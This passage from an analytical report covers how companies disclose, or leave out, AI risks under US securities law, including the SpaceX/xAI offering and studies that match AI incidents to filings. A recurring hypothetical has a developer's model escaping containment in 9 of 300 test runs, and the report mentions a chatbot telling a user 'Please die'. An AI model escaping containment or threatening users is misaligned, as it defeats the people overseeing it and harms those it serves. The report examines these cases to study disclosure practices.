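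Many omissions are harder to notice than missing movie reviews. Psychologists use the term omission neglect for people's tendency to judge by the information in front of them without noticing what is absent. Someone who reads the chapters on cyberattacks, bias and privacy in Larch's system card may finish with a firm opinion of the model's safety. Because the card never mentions containment, the reader doesn't think to ask why it is missing. Skepticism can't help at this point, because the reader hasn't noticed that anything was left out.

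Li, Peitz and Zhao modelled a seller whose product contains an ingredient that may be harmful, where some consumers don't know that such a hazard exists. The seller can disclose how much of the ingredient the product contains, mention only that the ingredient may carry a risk, or say nothing. It is more likely to advertise the information if its product is good, if many consumers already know of the hazard, and if advertising would alert few others to it. A seller whose customers have never thought about a hazard therefore has good reason not to mention it, even if its product is fairly safe.

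Readers seem to become more skeptical of silence with experience, since Jin and colleagues found that they were not skeptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. This helps little with AI safety, because readers rarely find out what a silent developer knew. Moviegoers learned how good a film was within two hours of buying a ticket, and films withheld from critics still earned more.

To counter omission neglect, something has to draw readers' attention to what is missing. For example, before opening any system card, a hospital could list the tests it wants to see. It could also compare Larch's card with a rival's that has a chapter on containment. A required statement that there was nothing to report would draw every reader's attention to the gap.

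### Careful and careless companies can look the same

Many of the best companies may say nothing about AI risk, although in the unraveling argument they are the first to disclose. Suppose two banks use AI to help decide who gets a loan. One checks every month whether the system treats applicants fairly, and the other has never checked. If neither mentions the subject in public, customers and investors cannot tell them apart.

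*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among the world's largest companies, most of which do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to protect a competitive advantage. Companies that do disclose gain little credit and may even attract criticism, because disclosing AI risks is not yet the norm.

In terms of Verrecchia's model, the reward for publishing is small and the cost is high, so careful companies stay silent along with careless ones. Readers can't tell the two apart by their silence, just as they can't tell from Larch's system card whether Larch is unaware of a risk or concealing it. They are therefore right not to treat silence as bad news, so careful companies have no reason to speak up. This situation can last indefinitely even if no one is making a mistake.

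Merely acknowledging a risk would not help the careful bank much, because the careless bank could also write that AI "may produce unfair outcomes". Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can disclose a risk as a symbolic gesture without doing anything about it. To set itself apart, the careful bank would have to publish something the careless bank could not copy, such as the results of its monthly checks.

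Security is a weak excuse for complete silence. Saeri and colleagues note that a company can state that its AI systems have security vulnerabilities without describing its defenses. The main drawback of naming a risk is possible criticism, which should lessen as more companies name theirs.

### Whether expert readers are skeptical enough

The most hopeful reply is that ordinary readers' mistakes don't matter much. Large investors influence share prices more than casual readers do, and their analysts are paid to be suspicious. Specialist watchdogs can read every system card and publicize what is missing. On this view, a few skeptical experts could restart unraveling even if ordinary readers don't treat silence as bad news.

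Expert skepticism would correct the errors that Jin and colleagues found, but it would not remove the uncertainty in Dye's model about whether a company has a result to disclose. In that model, companies hide bad results even though every reader is rational. Experts can reduce the uncertainty by comparing a developer's promises with its published results, or by talking to the contractors who run the tests. Readers may then come to believe that 90% of developers have a result instead of 50%. The cutoff below which developers stay silent would fall from 0.41 to 0.24, so about the worst quarter of results would still be hidden.

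Companies also withhold information that expert readers can tell they have. Smith cites research which found that companies often redact contracts they have to file with the SEC, and that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times. Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure is the likelier explanation for this silence, and more skepticism from readers would not remove that cost.

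Investors' narrower interest in safety also limits disclosure. Suppose they give the quality of a company's safety work only a fifth of its full weight, like the shareholders in the earlier release example. Publishing then earns a company only a fifth as much but costs the same. A cost of 0.1, which previously kept the worst 20% of companies from publishing, would now keep all of them from publishing, even if investors were as skeptical as Milgrom's buyer.

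Watchdogs care about the full harm, but they don't set prices or decide what companies may sell. They depend on customers, journalists or officials to act on what they find. Film critics are a discouraging precedent. They know when a studio has not shown them a film, but withheld films still did well.

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. According to Smith, managers issue more bad-news forecasts than these models can explain, possibly because they want a reputation for candor or fear that investors will sue them over a late disclosure. Both motives depend on the truth coming out eventually, which may never happen with a safety test known only to Larch and its contractor.

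The hopeful view is most convincing for investors and lenders who can negotiate. A lender can refuse to lend until Larch signs a statement that it has disclosed every failed safety test, with penalties if the statement is false. That lender is close to the buyer in Milgrom's model, who can check that the seller has reported everything. Larch would then have to reveal the 9 escapes or lose the loan. But the lender would probably read about them under a confidentiality agreement, and the public system card would not change.

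## Which omissions securities law reaches

Most investors can't make Larch sign a statement that it has disclosed every failed safety test, so they rely on securities law. Under US law, an investor who sues over an omission must show that the missing fact was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and that the company was wrong to leave it out. Many AI safety facts are not material, and investors often can't show that the company was wrong to omit a fact when its annual report avoided the subject altogether.

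### What matters to a reasonable investor

The Supreme Court set the basic test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). TSC's shareholders were voting on a sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC. A shareholder complained that the two companies had left out facts about National's influence over TSC. The lower court had applied the law to any omitted fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this was too broad, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, or in other words that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

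Financial materiality depends on the total mix of information available to investors. That mix includes news reports and other public information, so a company can sometimes defend an omission by showing that investors already knew the omitted fact. If investors know that every developer's models sometimes escape from test systems, one more escape may not change the mix much, but an escape rate ten times higher than at rival companies probably would.

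*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic Inc. publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price that came with the merger. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. Lawyers often treat this as multiplying the two, though the Court set no threshold for the result.

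### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose Larch's shares are worth $200 billion in total, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that one of its models will cause a disaster costing $10 trillion.

| Who bears the loss | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Larch's shareholders, through their shares | $200 billion | $200 million |

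Larch's shareholders can lose at most $200 billion, the value of their shares, because they don't have to pay the company's debts. Their expected loss is $200 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. If the disaster were ten times as bad, society's expected loss would rise to $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' would stay the same. Even human extinction would count as a $200 billion loss in this calculation. US securities law has no general test of impact materiality, under which a company's activity can be material because of its effect on people even if it costs the company nothing.

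The probability is even harder to settle. If reasonable experts put it anywhere between 0.01% and 5%, the expected loss to shareholders is between $20 million and $10 billion. An expected loss of $20 million is negligible for a company of Larch's size, but most investors would want to know about one of $10 billion, and a court would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

The omitted fact is also usually a piece of evidence about the risk of disaster, such as the 9 escapes in Larch's 300 test runs, rather than the disaster itself. Its importance depends on how much it changes an investor's estimate of that risk. If the escapes raised the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected loss would rise by $400 million, or 0.2% of Larch's value, which is less than the share price might move on an ordinary day.

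Investors could reasonably reply that the Court described a balance, so a judge could give extra weight to an event that would destroy the whole company. They could add that a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would also lose far more than its stake in Larch. But *Basic* measures magnitude against the company's own activity, so the fund would be asking the court to extend the test.

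Safety facts are more likely to be material for ordinary commercial reasons. A failed test can delay a product, drive away a customer or lead a regulator to block a release, and an analyst can estimate the cost of each.

### Silence and half-truths

Even a material omission is not always grounds for a lawsuit. The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a type with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulfur oil was shrinking, and its share price fell about 41%.

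Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main rule against securities fraud. It argued that Macquarie had broken a separate SEC rule, Item 303, which requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. The Court held unanimously that breaking Item 303 was not enough, because Rule 10b-5(b) covers lies and half-truths (statements that mislead because of what they leave out) but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert has told a half-truth, while one who says nothing about it has made a pure omission.

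Moab replied that investors know companies must report known trends, so a report that mentions none implies that there are none. Economists would recognize this reasoning from the theory of unraveling. The Court rejected Moab's argument because the rule requires a misleading statement, and under that reading, every omission of a required fact would have created one. Moab also warned that companies would gain broad immunity for fraudulent omissions. The Court answered that investors could still sue over half-truths and that the SEC could still enforce Item 303.

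The ruling gives companies a reason to avoid difficult subjects in their annual reports. If Larch writes a page about containment and leaves out the 9 escapes, investors can call the page a half-truth, but they have much less basis for a claim if Larch never mentions containment. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open what makes a statement a half-truth, so lower courts have to decide how much a company can leave out about a subject it has raised.

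### Warnings about things that have already happened

Risk factors are a common source of half-truth claims because companies tend to write them in the conditional. A company might warn that a security breach "could" harm its business when it already knows that one has occurred.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on such an omission in *In re Alphabet* (2021), a case against Google's parent company. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Alphabet's annual report had warned in general terms about privacy and security failures. Its next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the bug, which Google had already fixed. The court held that investors could sue despite the fix, because a warning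 about a purely future risk can mislead them if the risk has already materialized. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that misuse of users' data could harm its reputation and business. Investors alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Facebook had presented the misuse as hypothetical when it had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

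Both rulings came before any trial, so neither court found that the company had committed fraud. Other courts are less receptive to these claims. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are about the future and are unlikely to mislead investors about the present.

Companies can reduce this legal risk without giving any details, as Meta did when it changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" in its warning about AI agents.

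### Why a prospectus carries more liability

Buyers in an initial public offering have no earlier annual reports or market price to guide them, so they rely heavily on a document written by the company raising money from them. Congress gave them extra protection in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, including the prospectus. Like Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 prohibits false statements and half-truths, but it also prohibits omitting any material fact "required to be stated therein". The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Macquarie*, reasoning that Congress knew how to create liability for pure omissions and had done so for registration statements.

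For AI risks, Items 303 and 105 are the most likely sources of such a requirement. Item 105, which governs the risk factors section, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. It also discourages generic warnings, and a company that includes them must put them at the end of the section under their own heading.

Section 11 also makes the company strictly liable for its prospectus, whatever its managers knew. The legal protection that often shields forecasts in later reports doesn't cover initial public offerings.

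Under this rule, a court judges the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect, so a failed test the following week can't make it misleading. Buyers must be able to trace their shares to that registration statement, and they can't recover more than the offering price. A company can still avoid liability for saying nothing about a risk if it didn't know about it. Item 303 covers only known trends, and the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, read a similar limit into the predecessor of Item 105 in *Silverstrand Investments v. AMAG Pharmaceuticals* (2013).

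### One failed test under each rule

Suppose Larch is about to sell shares to the public and knows about the 9 escapes. A bank that provides 15% of Larch's revenue can cancel its contract if the model fails Larch's containment standard. Larch's managers think the bank is 40% likely to cancel once it learns of the result.

The expected loss is 40% of 15%, or 6% of revenue. Under *Basic*, that is a fairly high probability of a large loss for the company. Under *TSC*, a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important, and it isn't in the total mix of information because only Larch and its contractor know about it. The fact is therefore probably material. Whether securities law reaches the omission depends on what Larch writes and where.

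| What Larch writes about containment | Investors' claim over an annual report (Rule 10b-5(b)) | Investors' claim over a prospectus (Section 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably none, unless the silence makes another statement misleading | Strong if Item 303 or Item 105 required the fact |
| "Our models could escape from containment." | Strong in the Ninth Circuit, weaker in the Sixth | Strong, with no need to prove that Larch meant to mislead |
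| "We test containment extensively." | Possible, though Larch would argue that this is true and too vague to rely on | Possible, with the same defense |
| The result, the standard and the bank's right to cancel | None over this fact | None over this fact |

If the contractor had never sent Larch the results, a claim over the annual report would probably fail, because nobody at Larch would have known of the escapes or been reckless about them. A claim over the second sentence in the prospectus could still succeed, but a claim over complete silence there would be less certain, given the limits on what Items 303 and 105 require.

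Without the bank's contract, the model would still escape in 3% of runs and the danger to the public would be the same, but Larch would have no obvious financial loss to report. Its lawyers could plausibly conclude that the result isn't material. Even the misleading sentence in the prospectus might then bring no liability, because a half-truth creates liability only if it leaves out a material fact.

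### Whether AI needs its own disclosure rule

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wants more specific requirements. It voted 14 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Under the proposal, as summarized in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would define what they mean by AI and explain how the board oversees its use, if it does. They would also report any material effects of AI on their internal operations and consumer products.

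The committee's main complaint was that companies' AI disclosures are inconsistent. It cited figures that 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, but only 15% disclose anything about how their boards oversee AI. It argued that companies overstate or underreport their AI activities partly because they are unsure what counts as material. To limit the burden, it suggested fitting the requirements into existing rules and giving companies up to a year to prepare.

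SEC Chairman Paul Atkins thinks the existing principles are enough because they already require companies to report material information, whatever its cause. He urged the agency to "resist the temptation" to write detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether the SEC should "force conformity" when companies use AI in different ways. A uniform rule could lead companies with little to report to file pages of similar text, and a definition of AI written in 2025 might soon be out of date. The recommendation does not bind the SEC, and Crowell & Moring judged at the time that the agency was unlikely to adopt it.

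Existing principles work better against misleading statements than against silence. If a binding rule required companies to disclose a particular fact, omitting it from a prospectus could violate Section 11, and the SEC would have a definite requirement to enforce in annual reports. Guidance would have less force. Even if the SEC created a new requirement, such as the proposed current-report item for AI incidents, private investors suing over an annual report would still have to show a half-truth after *Macquarie*.

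The committee's proposal would also do little to make companies disclose safety testing. Larch could comply by defining AI, naming the responsible board committee and describing its products. It would not have to mention a failed containment test unless the test had a material effect on the business.

So far, the best-known AI cases in securities law have mostly been about exaggeration. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, known as AI washing. Shareholders sued Apple in June 2025, alleging that it had overstated how soon an AI-enhanced Siri would be ready. These cases are easier to bring than a case about a missing safety result, because investors can compare a specific public claim with the product.

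### The SpaceX offering

SpaceX's initial public offering was an early test of how these rules apply to a frontier developer. SpaceX's merger with xAI, which makes the Grok models, closed on February 2, 2026, and valued xAI at $250 billion. The company submitted a confidential draft prospectus on March 30 and published a revised version on May 20.

In May, Guidelight AI Standards and other AI safety groups published a letter about what they called xAI's "unpriced risks". Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, founded Guidelight to improve safety practices at frontier developers. Hedley told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst "nearly across the board" among leading developers, and that this could expose SpaceX to more trouble with regulators. Such trouble is a possible cost to shareholders, and securities law can take a public safety concern into account in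 that form.

SpaceX had already addressed part of this concern. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported on April 23 that SpaceX had warned in its draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into such images. The May letter therefore can't have prompted that warning.

In the June 3 version, SpaceX named Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as sources of heightened risk, including from nonconsensual imagery. It disclosed investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children. It also said it had lost access to certain markets and identified an Irish privacy inquiry into Grok that began in February 2026.

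That disclosure is more specific than many risk factors, and it would be hard for an investor to claim that SpaceX had hidden the investigations. The same passages contain no figures for how many such images Grok had produced or how often its safeguards failed. Item 105 does not specifically require those figures, though critics of xAI's safety practices could reasonably want them. Investors would have to show that the figures were material in themselves or that omitting them made the rest of the disclosure misleading.

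SpaceX described the images as the subject of "allegations", which might still be a half-truth if its managers already knew that the allegations were correct. Staff warnings could help show what they knew. A former xAI engineer has claimed in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SpaceX also began its risk factors with a notice that the past events it mentioned were only examples and did not indicate whether other risks had already materialized. A court following *Alphabet* might not accept such a general notice as a defense for a specific warning that misled investors.

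SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, made a different complaint in a letter to the SEC on June 16. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group objected to three omissions:

- Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March.
- Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".
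- SpaceX had not discussed whether to test xAI's assets for impairment, a fall in their recoverable value that a company must record in its accounts.

The complaint about departures is the most promising legal claim. SpaceX warned that "continued turnover" could hurt morale and make it harder to expand its AI business. It disclosed that people were leaving but not that they included most of xAI's founders, so a buyer could call the warning a half-truth. The AI business was also important to the company, accounting for 76% of its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX could argue that Musk's public post had already made the departures part of the total mix of information available to investors.

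The impairment complaint is weaker than the $250 billion valuation makes it look. SpaceX accounted for the merger as a combination of companies under common control, so under US accounting rules xAI's assets would normally keep their existing book values instead of being revalued at the deal price. SpaceX as a whole had only $102 billion of assets on its balance sheet at the end of March. It might still have needed to test xAI's assets for impairment, but any write-down would have started from a figure much smaller than $250 billion.

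SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it could complain to the SEC but could not sue as a misled buyer. Its letter also came too late to affect the offering. Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged a delay in a letter to the SEC, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on June 10. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on June 11, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Filing of Final Prospectus* (2026), and the shares began trading the next day.

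McKenna and Usvyatsky's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that SEC staff sent 56 comments on the SpaceX prospectus in the first of four rounds, compared with a first-round average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings. McKenna and Usvyatsky matched some of these comments to changes SpaceX made before the offering, including changes to its risk factors. But the SEC did not publish the correspondence until July 13, a month after trading began. Investors in the offering could compare the leaked or published drafts, as National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) recommended, but could not see what the SEC had asked.

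SpaceX also prohibits investor class actions and sends disputes with investors to arbitration or the Texas Business Court, an arrangement that lawyers expect investors to challenge, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. If the courts uphold it, strict liability for the prospectus will be harder to enforce in practice. Someone who bought 10 shares at the offering price of $135 and lost 20% would have a $270 claim, which is rarely worth pursuing individually.

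The first US states to sue SpaceX over Grok's alleged safety failures relied on consumer protection law. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok let people make and distribute nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, including images depicting children, and that the company had falsely marketed Grok and X as generally safe, according to The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026). SpaceX had warned investors about this risk in detail in its prospectus five months earlier, but that warning does not settle whether the company misled Grok's users.

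## What company filings name and what they miss

Most large US companies now warn investors about AI in their filings, but few are as specific as SpaceX, which named particular products and investigations in its prospectus.

### The growth in AI warnings

In 2023, 12% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index named AI as a material risk in their annual reports. The share reached 72% in 2025, according to The Conference Board (2025), a business research group that counted reports available by August 15. The group's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%*, which uses data from December 2025, puts the share at 83%. The group's definition of AI includes robotics, automation and machine learning (Vien, 2025), so some of these warnings may concern technology that companies have used for years.

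Larger samples show the same jump from a lower base. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched the annual reports of more than 7,000 US companies and found AI terms in the risk factors of 4% of reports for 2020 and 43% of reports for 2024. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. In 2025, 58% of reports from London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6% from AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter governance rules. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a similar shift after 2023 among 350 large European companies.

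The growth doesn't show that AI had started causing problems at these companies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of US companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes the drafting of risk factors as inherently defensive and often influenced by peers.

The best evidence on timing comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who recorded 972 occasions between 2016 and 2026 on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first quarter of 2024 alone. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous 12 months. Most companies seem to have added AI warnings in response to public attention to AI rather than their own experience with it.

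### What the warnings contain

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. The average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulations and copyright claims, and 8 on competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals. It had 5 on risks to society, mostly cyberattacks, fraud and privacy. The researchers found nothing on job losses, environmental harm, dangerous AI capabilities or damage to the information people rely on. The largest technology companies tended to attribute risks to society to other people's faulty data or misuse, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems.

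Much of the language was generic, but the researchers did not measure how much. Jaworski and Sutton tried to, by having a language model grade each passage on AI risk as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" is moderate, because it mentions an area of risk but not how the harm would come about or what the company is doing about it. A passage would be substantive if the company wrote that it had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a specific date.

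In 2025, 643 of the 1,561 UK reports mentioned AI risk. Of those 643, 67 were graded mainly substantive, which is 10% of the reports with a warning and 4.3% of all reports. Most of the rest were graded moderate. The 10% share has barely changed since 2023, so detailed warnings have grown only about as fast as vague ones. The grades are approximate. They are also generous in one respect, because a company could get the top grade by describing its controls and budget without giving the likelihood or severity of the harm, which a reader would need in order to act.

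Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations. Boards may lack the data to be specific, or companies may be mentioning AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Annual reports may encourage hedged language about any new risk. A specific statement could also expose a company to lawsuits or alarm its investors. The text of the reports can't show which explanation is right.

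The 50 companies that Partnership on AI reviewed covered commercial and legal topics most often. Across financial, sustainability and AI reports, 84% of the companies covered the risk of breaking laws or facing liability, and 80% covered cybersecurity breaches and system failures. Fewer covered fairness and bias (64%), effects on workers (32%), or effects on national or global security (6%). Companies often listed bias, privacy and accuracy as risks without saying how likely or severe they were, or how they were changing. Some mentioned in their formal reports that they publish system cards, but none included the cards' findings.

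Current reports (Form 8-K) are even less informative about safety. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related current reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified the tone of those with enough text as positive in 4,952 cases (two-thirds), negative in 1,367 and neutral in 1,121. Most of the reports concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results, and safety rarely came up.

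The positive tone is weak evidence of concealment, because a company can announce a cloud contract in a current report without hiding anything. The form has no item for AI incidents, and companies most often filed AI news under a voluntary catch-all item. The largest technology companies rarely used the form for AI. Amazon filed 14 of these reports in almost three years, and Alphabet filed 9.

### Matching incidents to warnings

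These reviews measure what companies wrote, but researchers need a separate record of what went wrong to measure what companies left out. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and merged reports of the same event. They also gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident.

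A language model read each incident record and the articles it cited, then assigned the record one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities or fraud. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 74 earlier lists of AI risks. The model then looked for the same types in the risk factors of the filings, reading every sentence that mentioned AI and the sentences on either side. Of 7,495 such passages, only 2,367 named a type of AI harm.

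The model had to support each label with a quotation. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents (Cohen's kappa of 0.92) and 100 passages (0.89). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether its next annual or quarterly report named it. A current report about the incident also counted as disclosure afterwards. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents. Another 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident.

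| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, a graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework about the challenges of aging. The chatbot called the student "a burden on society" and wrote "Please die." The incident counts as covered because Alphabet's January 2024 annual report had listed "harmful content" among the possible problems with its AI, along with inaccuracies, discrimination and several others. In its next annual report, Alphabet added violations of publicity rights to the list and changed nothing about harmful content.

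In the other incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not name this type of risk before or after the incident, so the incident counts as missed. Alphabet had written that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but that is too vague to identify a type of harm. The difference between the two outcomes is real but small, because nobody could have learned from the "covered" warning how often Gemini threatened its users.

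Companies seldom improved a warning after an incident. In 378 of the 845 covered cases they left the relevant passage unchanged, and in 368 they edited it without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 incidents were followed by a revision that named the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla made one of these revisions in July 2022, after a fatal crash, by naming its Full Self-Driving feature. Companies themselves reported only 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 incidents. Similarly, Jaworski and Sutton found descriptions of actual harm caused by AI in only four of the 9,821 UK reports they studied.

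### Harm to the company and harm to society

The 50% average combines very different rates for different kinds of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. The rate was 2% for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which affect society at large and include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power.

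The researchers argue that companies disclose a risk when somebody can make them pay for it. A carmaker whose driver-assistance system causes crashes faces recalls and lawsuits, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk type before 93% of its incidents. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or leave. But when a search engine or social network degrades public debate, the harm spreads across millions of people, and hardly any of them has a legal claim.

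Fraud supports this explanation. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, even though fraud sounds like an obvious business risk. In most of them, someone else misused the company's system, for example to run scam advertisements with deepfakes on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

A company's size also affects what it discloses. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports before or after the accident. The cost was probably trivial for a company that large. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple had done so before 12 of its 72.

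Disclosure has improved. Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. The missed share fell most for discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society, from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* also cites a count showing that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year.

However, the number of incidents that companies left out of their warnings stayed between about 25 and 35 per quarter, while the number they disclosed rose from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. For harms to society, companies missed 99% of incidents before 2024 and 96% since.

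One innocent explanation would be that harms to society happen to involve companies, or years, with few AI warnings of any kind. The researchers tested this by randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. Suppose a company has eight system failures and two harms to society in a year, and discloses only system failures in its filings. After a shuffle, every incident, including the two harms to society, has an 80% chance of being labelled a system failure, the type the company disclosed.

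In the real data, companies had disclosed the risk type before 1% of harms to society and 62% of system failures, compared with 29% and 54% in the shuffles. Companies that warn about other AI risks are therefore leaving out harms to society in particular. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type before 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

### How far the matching can be trusted

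Matching by risk type is lenient. Two language models checked 94 covered incidents, and each found that the company's passage described the right kind of harm in 89. But almost half of those passages were general statements about the company's AI. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. A stricter test would leave well under half of incidents covered.

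The 98% missed rate for harms to society depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The rate fell to 58% when they used seven broad domains instead of 24 types, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. It fell to 33% when any mention of any AI harm counted. Companies missed harms to society more often than system failures under every version, but the gap was much narrower under the loosest one, where the rates were 33% and 20%.

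The sample also leaves out developers that did not yet file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which accounts for more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases rely on news coverage, so they contain few incidents at obscure companies.

The most important limitation is that the researchers had no data on what incidents cost. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing, in which case omitting it is consistent with the investor's test, or it may have cost a lot and the company failed to say so. For harms to society, the researchers think it more likely that missed incidents cost the company nothing, because companies disclose privacy and discrimination risks more often and those harms have identifiable victims. This is reasonable, but it is still an inference. They do not treat a missed incident as a breach of the law.

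### What the largest companies acknowledge anywhere

Companies might discuss harm to society in documents other than securities filings, so Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. These included an annual report from every company, plus sustainability reports, AI policies and web pages where they existed. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and a human reviewer checked every result. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections. The email reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

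Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. These figures do not contradict the finding that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclose AI as a risk, because the two studies count different things. The 24 risks do not include losing customers to a rival with better AI or the cost of complying with new AI laws, which are among the most common topics in US filings. A company could write about both at length and still acknowledge none of the 24 risks. The first study also includes many companies based outside the United States.

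The researchers compared these results with a survey of 272 AI risk experts, who judged how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe and three others.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | By the 1,000 largest (estimate) | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% | Yes |
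| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% | No |
| False information | 16% | 9% | Yes |
| AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
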